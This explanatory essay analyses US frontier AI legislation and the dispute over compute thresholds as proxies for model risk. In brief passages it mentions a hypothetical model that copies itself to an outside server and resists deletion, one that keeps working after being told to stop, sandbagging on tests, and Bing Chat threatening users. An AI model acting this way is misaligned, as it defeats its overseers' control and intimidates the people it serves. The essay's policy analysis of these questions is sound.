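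Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that its threshold covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could turn out to be just as dangerous, and so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict requirements to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was deployed in a risky setting. A year later, he signed a law that used the same threshold.

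### SB 53 and its descendants

That law, SB 53, implements the advice of a working group that Newsom set up after the veto. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's bill analysis described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

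SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches catastrophic risk, and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It does not impose a duty of reasonable care. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty.

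New York's legislature went further in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

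The original RAISE Act was also the only one of these texts with a separate threshold for distillation. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. At the hypothetical price of $2.50 an hour and the same utilisation, $5 million buys about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirty-fifth of the compute in the main definition. Applying the threshold still required judgement, because the act counted the technique as distillation only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities".

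Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definitions and drops the distillation clause, the safeguards requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It also lowers the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. In some respects it is stricter than California's SB 53. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

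Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act follows the California and New York definitions but also requires an independent audit. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would put California's definition into federal law, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

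| Text | Compute line (operations) | Revenue or cost line | Harm definition | Open-textured duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data; clusters at 10^20 per second | None | No figures; "serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | Mainly reporting |
| SB 1047, final text (2024, vetoed) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm |
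| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Review the "adequacy" of mitigations; make no "materially false or misleading" statement |
| RAISE, original (2025) | 10^26; no separate compute line for distilled models | Compute cost above $100 million; $5 million for distilled models | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | "Appropriate safeguards"; no deployment with "unreasonable risk" |
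| RAISE, amended (2026) | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with the framework described "in detail" |
| SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus an audit of compliance |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | 10^26 | California's wording, according to Maldonado | Outside Maldonado's comparison | Outside Maldonado's comparison |

### What the numbers decide

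People often describe these laws as bright-line rules because of their threshold of 10^26 operations, and the description fits the question of who is covered. For example, if a hypothetical company has revenue of $800 million and has trained a chatbot model with 2 × 10^26 operations, its accountants and engineers can quickly establish that it is a large frontier developer under SB 53.

Some words in these laws still need interpretation. A foundation model must be trained on a "broad data set" and suit "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably not meet the second condition. The state laws also lack the executive order's separate threshold for biological models, so they don't cover a specialist biology model trained with 10^24 operations. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model may also fall outside SB 53, which defines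 a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". These doubts affect few companies, though, and it would be hard to dispute that a model measured at twice the threshold exceeds it.

A covered company has some duties with exact deadlines. It must review its framework every year, publish changes within 30 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death. But it only has to publish a change that is a "material modification", and the yearly review requires updates only "as appropriate".

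The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures set how severe the harm must be, but only the word "material" addresses how likely it must be. A company that puts the chance of such an event at one in 10,000 cannot tell from the statute whether that is high enough to count. A full risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, specifies both severity and likelihood.

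The figures also produce odd results. Under SB 53 the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped with thirty separate poisonings, each killing five people, would not meet the threshold despite 150 deaths. The original RAISE Act had no such condition. SB 53 also excludes drops in share value, so an attack that cut a company's market value by billions of dollars would count only for the property it damaged.

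SB 53 lets companies define its most important technical criteria. Each large frontier developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Violating its own framework is against the law, which makes the developer's promises enforceable but also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep them vague. A company will rarely be caught breaking a pledge to "evaluate models appropriately", whereas it can be caught skipping a named test that it pledged to run before every release.

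The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses similar language but adds an outside check. It requires an auditor to report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer. This makes the judgement more independent, but the auditor still has to decide which failures are substantial.

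These laws mostly use fixed numbers to set who is covered and open standards to set much of what those developers must do. The open standards have also become less demanding. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act applied them to a developer's safety precautions, which a court could have found inadequate. The current laws apply them mainly to descriptions and disclosures. A company with weak safeguards can comply with SB 53 if it describes them honestly and follows its own framework.

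### Why words leave gaps

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why no legislature can remove this kind of uncertainty. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he called open texture. A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. Better drafting would settle that case but leave others, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. For example, nobody has had to weigh park visitors' quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car until someone brings one to the park.

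One form of catastrophic risk in SB 53 involves a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that copies itself onto an outside server and resists deletion is a clear case. It is less clear whether a model evades control if it spends a minute finishing a task after its user tells it to stop. Engineers can time the delay, but they can't tell from it what the legislature meant by control.

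Hart argued that legal systems need some rules that people can apply to themselves without asking an official, and that they also need to leave other questions open until a concrete case shows what is at stake. Where circumstances vary too much for a rule fixed in advance, a legislature can state a general aim and let an agency fill in the details, or it can require due care and let courts judge each case. American AI law has tried versions of both approaches, the first in the executive order's instruction to the Department of Commerce and the second in SB 1047.

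### Kaplow's arithmetic

Louis Kaplow, an American economist and legal scholar, turned the choice into a comparison of costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Settling a rule's content in advance takes research and negotiation. With a standard, lawmakers postpone that work, so companies must pay for advice on what the law probably requires, and courts must decide what it did require. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. A simplified version of the comparison is:

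Total cost = W + n × A

W is the effort of writing the law, n is the number of times someone has to apply it, and A is the effort each application takes. A rule has a higher W and a lower A than a standard. It takes less effort overall when n is large, because lawmakers do the work once and others don't have to repeat it. Millions of drivers make decisions about speed each day, so a numerical speed limit soon saves more effort than it took to set.

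Frontier AI laws may cover only about ten developers, and the technology changes so quickly that a detailed rule might need rewriting every year. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule on safeguards costs $6 million to write and $100,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $400,000 to apply each time. If ten developers each make one release decision a year for six years, they apply the law 60 times.

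| Law in force for six years | Cost with 10 developers | Cost with 1,000 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $25 million | $2,401 million |
| Rule, written once | $12 million | $606 million |
| Rule, rewritten every two years | $24 million | $618 million |
| Rule, rewritten every year | $42 million | $636 million |

With ten developers, a rule costs much less than a standard if it lasts and much more if lawmakers must rewrite it every year. The two cost about the same if lawmakers rewrite the rule every two years. With a thousand developers, the rule is clearly cheaper however often they revise it. A small number of regulated developers doesn't favour a standard by itself, but it can when combined with rapid change.

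Kaplow's reasoning also helps explain why the state laws combine a number with open wording. Anyone who trains a large model has to ask whether the law applies. A rule suits this frequent question because a single compute figure is easy to write, and most developers can see at once that they are far below it. Only the few developers above the line have to ask what adequate precautions require. A standard can suit that question because it comes up less often and a detailed answer could soon be out of date.

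The table leaves out losses from mistakes, which could outweigh everything in it. If an outdated rule increases the chance of a $1 billion accident by 1 percentage point, it adds $10 million in expected losses. With ten developers, that is enough to make the two-year rule clearly worse than the standard. But a standard can also fail if companies misjudge what it requires or don't expect anyone to enforce it. Kaplow thought people are more likely to learn what the law requires, and therefore to obey it, when learning it costs less.

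A rule can have many conditions, as the original RAISE Act did with its compute, cost and distillation tests, and a court can apply a standard crudely. He also warned that critics often overlook this when they compare a crude rule with a subtle standard and blame the rule for catching the wrong cases. Much of the over-inclusion in these laws comes from the simplicity of their numbers, not from fixing the content in advance.

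### The case for each

People who favour precise rules argue first that developers need to know in advance what the law requires. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how it will behave once released. Under a ban on "unreasonable risk", a jury may judge that decision after people have died, when almost any precaution looks inadequate. Precise rules also help a weak enforcer. A state attorney general can prove that a company missed a 72-hour deadline with two dated documents, but proving that its safeguards were unreasonable requires experts who understand the model as well as the company does. Precise rules also give officials less room to punish companies they dislike or excuse companies they favour.

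The argument for standards is that they can adapt as knowledge changes and are harder to evade. A statute that required a particular safety test in 2024 might still require it after researchers had shown that unsafe models could pass. A developer can avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by keeping a training run just under it or by distilling a large model into a small one, but neither step avoids a duty of reasonable care that applies to every developer. Standards also discourage what Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, call a box-ticking attitude, in which a company completes the listed steps and ignores a danger that isn't on the list.

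The small number of developers weakens the argument that fixed rules give companies notice of what the law requires, since companies with over $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers and can ask the regulator what it expects. It strengthens the argument that fixed rules limit officials' discretion, because an official who regulates ten companies knows each of them, and so does the politician who appointed the official. For the content of safety duties, the case for standards still seems stronger while testing methods change this quickly, provided that someone competent and independent applies the standards. Otherwise, developers can decide for themselves what is reasonable and rarely have to defend their decisions.

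### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with broad standards, which they call principles, and the few specific rules that are already justified. One such principle is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure". They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that the government urgently build up its own expertise. As knowledge improves, they say, the requirements should gradually become more specific. For example, a general duty to test for dangerous capabilities could become a duty to follow a named protocol.

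Schuett and colleagues state that the proposal depends on seven assumptions. Three are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Two more are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last two are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better from the start.

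The proposal assumes that developers know the most about safety practices, which is a reason to let them work out what a principle requires. But it also assumes that they have an interest in choosing an interpretation that is cheap to follow. Close oversight is meant to reconcile these assumptions, and without it the proposal amounts to self-regulation.

The state laws follow only part of this plan. SB 53 starts with less than a principle, mostly requiring companies to describe and follow their own approach. New York has done more to build capacity, since its amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for the office's costs and lets it require further reports. Illinois requires annual audits. None of the three laws sets a timetable for turning early experience into more specific safety duties, and much of that work would need new legislation.

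### Who may change the number

The laws also differ in who can change the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 let the Department of Commerce replace the order's definition altogether. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but not change the cost threshold. In the state laws that have been enacted, the legislatures kept the decision. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, and the New York and Illinois agencies can suggest updates in their annual reports.

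New York's office can make rules to implement the act, which might let it explain what "material modification" means. It probably could not raise the act's figure of 10^26 to 10^27, if New York courts follow the general principle that an agency may clarify a statutory definition but not override it.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, explain why legislators hesitate to let an agency change a law's definition of the models it covers. Frequent changes make planning harder for companies, an agency might extend the law far beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the expertise to do this well. They propose limiting the agency's choices in advance. A statute could allow changes only if the new definition still covers the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named harm, and could schedule regular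 reviews.

A federal law could assign updates to an agency, but they would still not be quick. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them before it issues a final rule. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates for this process ranging from six months to more than four years, with an average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, it grows eightfold in 1.5 years and 128-fold in 3.5. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", such as an urgent threat to national security, and Congress can order a faster procedure. Small changes may also take less time.

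Referring to a technical standard doesn't avoid the delay, because a federal regulation that incorporates one must name a particular version and does not change when the standards body publishes a new one. But Congress can adopt future versions, as it did in its definition of "drug", which refers to an outside reference work on medicines.

Courts also limit agencies' power to define statutory terms. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous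 and deferred to the department. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had clearly told the department to define the term.

The same could happen to a number that an agency attached to "frontier model". A statute that expressly authorized the agency to set the number would prevent most such challenges, but a very broad grant of authority could be challenged on other grounds. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That test is easy to meet at present, though some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Both limits apply to federal agencies, while a state agency's powers depend mainly on state law.

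Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold, and cites a projection from the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection shows the threshold falling behind the frontier. It is a weaker guide to the burden on companies, because it counts models and one developer may train several. The revenue threshold also keeps smaller companies out of the heaviest duties.

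Another kind of definition could cover different models over time without being amended. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points to American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new if it isn't on a government list. Frontier models could likewise be those that regulators don't yet understand, and a model would leave the category once they did. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" than a fixed quantity of compute. But someone would have to decide when a model was well enough understood, and a developer planning a new one would still need some measurable sign that it was unfamiliar.

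California's first review is due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so these criteria favour another compute threshold, even if compute tracks danger less closely than it did in 2023.

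## The dispute over training compute as a measure of risk

Both sides of the dispute over compute thresholds agree that training compute is not the same as risk, but they disagree about how closely the two are connected, whether the connection is weakening, and how much a law should rely on it. The main arguments date from the summer of 2024, when the EU's AI Act was about to enter into force and California's legislature was debating SB 1047.

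### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) connect compute to risk in three steps. First, more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct ones, and researchers call the regularities in this relationship scaling laws. Second, models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Third, more capable models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures have greater consequences.

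Each step is only a tendency, and the uncertainty accumulates. As a hypothetical example, if each step had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Supporters of training compute as a measure of risk defend it because it is practical. Developers can estimate it early enough to protect the model against theft, and cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data. The figure is also hard to lower without weakening the model if the methods stay the same. A company can more easily lower a benchmark score by making its model underperform on the test.

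Like Koessler and colleagues, Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter and tests to decide on safeguards. A developer above the threshold would report and run evaluations, and could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. A large audience is a sensible reason to check a platform for harm, though it doesn't in itself make the platform harmful.

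Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the related argument that how carefully a threshold must be set depends on the duty it triggers. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. If the only duty is to register a model, a badly placed threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden they consider practically negligible next to the risks. For a ban on deployment, they would want a careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time. Even then, they think compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well.

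When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he demanded that regulation rest on empirical evidence. Companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues see the lack of evidence as a reason to require reporting now.

This is a good answer to complaints about over-inclusion, but it helps less with under-inclusion, because a register that omits dangerous models misleads the government even if it costs little to run.

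### Efficiency gains

The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), draws heavily on her essay, so the two are not independent. Cohere also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models.

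Hooker accepts that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data from their training material. But these problems appear in models far below the legal thresholds, and no government has explained why a new danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

Her first objection is that better training methods and architectures let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to match an older model after t years is:

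C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Heim and Koessler found little research on the rate of improvement and no agreement on which measure of performance to use. The table shows how much the answer depends on that rate for a model originally trained with 10^25 operations.

| Years later | Compute needed at 3× a year | Compute needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
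| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, a developer needs 1/27 of the original compute at the lower rate (3× a year) and 1/216 at the higher rate (6× a year). At the higher rate, the compute for a run that originally took 10^25 operations would fall below 10^23, the figure the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, using a rather optimistic price. At that price, the later run would cost about $260,000 at the lower rate or $32,000 at the higher one, which many universities could afford.

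At these rates, the EU threshold would have to move in opposite directions depending on its purpose. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell threefold a year, a threshold that tracked that level would drop from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. A threshold that tracked the leading developers would rise to 6.4 × 10^26 over the same period if the largest runs grew fourfold a year, making it about 1,700 times as high as the first.

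Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency rate as an upper limit on how fast a threshold would need to fall. A given ability becomes less dangerous if society gets better at defending itself, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws. A threshold that tracked risk could then fall more slowly, or even rise.

Hooker's evidence comes partly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the best score rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. She also notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But these comparisons use model size, which is only loosely related to training compute, as the Commission's sample of models showed. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence against parameter counts as a guide to ability than against compute.

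A new architecture could also suddenly change the relationship between compute and performance. Hooker doubts that anyone could have predicted today's relationship from the methods in use before 2012, when a new kind of neural network transformed image recognition. Heim and Koessler expect any such shift to be gradual.

### Better data and distillation

Data quality also weakens the connection between training compute and ability. A developer who can remove 40 percent of the training tokens as duplicates or junk without harming the model uses about 40 percent less compute. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ in ability because one team chose its data better.

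The content of the training data also matters, particularly in biology. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the executive order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. She also notes that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a general science model, could work with such sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

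Heim and Koessler are unsure about this threshold as well. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a large number of developers. Data quality also affects these tools much more than general-purpose models, and researchers have not established scaling laws for them. The two sides largely agree here, and compute seems a weak basis for regulating specialised biology models.

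Distillation breaks the link between training compute and risk because the small model's total may leave out the compute used to train its parent, as the Commission's exemption shows. Unlike a general gain in efficiency, distillation requires a more capable model to exist already. A compute threshold can therefore still detect a new danger when it first appears in the large parent, but it is much less useful for tracking where the danger spreads afterwards.

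### Compute spent on answering

A model also uses compute each time it answers, which developers call inference compute. Training compute thresholds don't count it, although using more of it can make the same model perform much better.

One simple way to get better results from a trained model is to generate many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts raise the chance of success to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, without adding to the training compute. Another method is to have the model work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers.

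Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites research that found that improvements after the main training run, including some of these methods, could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, and at the upper end it would match models above the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler replied that such methods would probably not let a model skip several generations, and that some of them work better on larger models. If every developer uses these methods, the models with the most training compute are still the most capable. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements.

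In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use o1 as their main example of what compute thresholds miss. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think inference compute probably now contributes as much to the abilities of leading models as training compute does.

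The new models also cast doubt on Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that later fine-tuning usually used around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and many expected the share to grow. The Commission's decision to count later training now looks like the better choice.

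### Tools and systems

Developers rarely release a model on its own. They connect it to a search engine, let it run software, or have several models pass work to one another. These additions can make a system more capable without further training. Hooker gives the example of a user who loads sensitive biological data into a model that can read whole books at once, giving it knowledge it didn't acquire in training.

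Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. The company could create a serious risk by combining them, even if neither posed much risk alone.

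Cohere points out that adding together the training compute of every component could exaggerate the danger of a system made of many weak models, while counting each model separately could understate it. It compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, which doesn't distinguish a refrigerator from a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive and one that summarises patients' notes can take the same compute to train, but their mistakes can have very different consequences.

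Heim and Koessler agree that risks like these need rules about how people use AI, and say that most requirements in a full regulatory system should not depend on compute. Their main answer to Hooker is that she overlooks the limited role they give thresholds. This is a good answer to the complaint about hospitals and archives, because regulators don't need a compute threshold to regulate medical software. It is a weaker answer to the objection about inference compute, because even a first filter has to catch the most capable models, and the example of o1-mini suggests that some of them can fall below the threshold.

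Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for keeping compute thresholds because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's thresholds. The threshold will therefore probably keep working for the leading companies' largest models, but it misses smaller models and catches a growing number of ordinary ones.

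### How many models cross the line

In April 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 operations and estimated that 2 were above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch's database of notable models to forecast how these numbers would grow.

They began with the total compute available for AI. One forecast put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while historical data on training suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which produced a median of about 4.1. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes as developers had between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten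 of the largest.

The forecast also depends on how much of each year's training compute goes to the largest run. If one run takes half, few others can be nearly as large, but if it takes 5 percent, there could be 20 of that size. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

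| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027. That figure is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year.

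Kumar and Manning tested their method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of the actual counts fell within their 90 percent intervals. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data from the same years. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch's count of 24, is a somewhat better test, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to its recorded value.

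The totals could overstate or understate how many models a law will cover. They include some models that will never be on sale in the EU and others that may not be general-purpose. But the database leaves out models that never became notable, and the forecast doesn't count companies that modify someone else's model.

The counts also rely on estimates, because developers of closed models often publish neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 developers had officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP for only one model available in the EU. Outsiders had estimated the figures for others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

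Estimating the compute of closed models from 2026 is probably harder still, because more of that compute may go into later training and synthetic data that outsiders can't observe. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates that pre-training took 8.5 × 10^25 operations. If later training is 1 percent of the total, the total is about 8.6 × 10^25. If it is 20 percent, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. Even with a correct pre-training estimate, the analyst can't tell whether the model crosses the threshold.

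### What the proposed repairs would catch

Critics and defenders have proposed several repairs to the thresholds. The hypothetical cases below show how these proposals differ, assuming the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations. "Yes" means the law would cover the model or its developer.

| Invented case | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above a tenth of the largest run | Above 10^25 or a top test score | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
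|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre model, 2 × 10^25 operations; developer spends $200 million | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Small but very capable model, 2 × 10^24; developer spends $5 billion | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same small model from a start-up spending $50 million | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leading model, 3 × 10^26; developer spends $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

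The simplest fix is to raise the threshold. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, moving the EU threshold to 10^26 would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But by the end of 2027, 47 models would be above the new threshold, about as many as were above the old one two years earlier. A tenfold increase would therefore delay the growth in the count by about two years. It would exclude the mediocre model in the table but still miss the small, capable ones.

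A threshold set relative to the largest training run rises automatically as that run grows. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, which would give a regulator a fairly steady workload, although the 90 percent intervals range from 6 to 35. To make the threshold more predictable, they describe a version in which the regulator fixes it for three months at a time. A training run planned further ahead could still fall on a different side of the threshold than its developer expected.

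The bigger weakness of a relative threshold is that it can exempt models as dangerous as those it used to cover. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run. If that run grew from 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 operations would then escape the duties because a competitor had built a larger model. This makes sense if the purpose of the law is to study unfamiliar models, but much less if it is to control a particular ability.

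Hooker suggests setting the threshold each year at a percentile of the models released that year. Oddly, the number of models covered would then depend on how many weak models people release. If the law covers the top 10 percent of 100 models, it covers 10. If developers release another 400 trivial models, it covers 50, though the leading models haven't changed.

She would also use a risk index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere similarly suggests adding test results, the setting in which people use a model, and the number of people it could affect. Combined criteria can catch the small, capable models in the table if someone tests them, but the result depends heavily on how the rule combines the criteria. Requiring both high compute and a high score would exclude the mediocre model but still miss the small ones.

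An average score can hide a danger that the law is meant to address. Suppose an index scores biology, hacking and persuasion out of 10, and the law covers models that average at least 5. A model that scores 9 in biology and 1 in each of the others averages 3.7 and is not covered, while a model that scores 5 in everything is. Making a high score in any one area sufficient would fix this, though it would cover more models.

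Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that legal thresholds based on test scores also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This is a good argument for triggering the first reporting duties with something the company can't avoid learning. Nobody knows the number of users before release, but Heim and Koessler would use it alongside compute to cover the most widely used models.

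*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom set up after his veto, recommends that policymakers be able to change which measure a threshold uses, as well as the threshold's value. That would let a regulator abandon compute if it no longer tracked capability. It would also give the regulator more power over who has to comply, which legislators have been reluctant to grant.

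### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. Such a law would cover the leading companies' small models, their combined systems and the models they use only internally. It could also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

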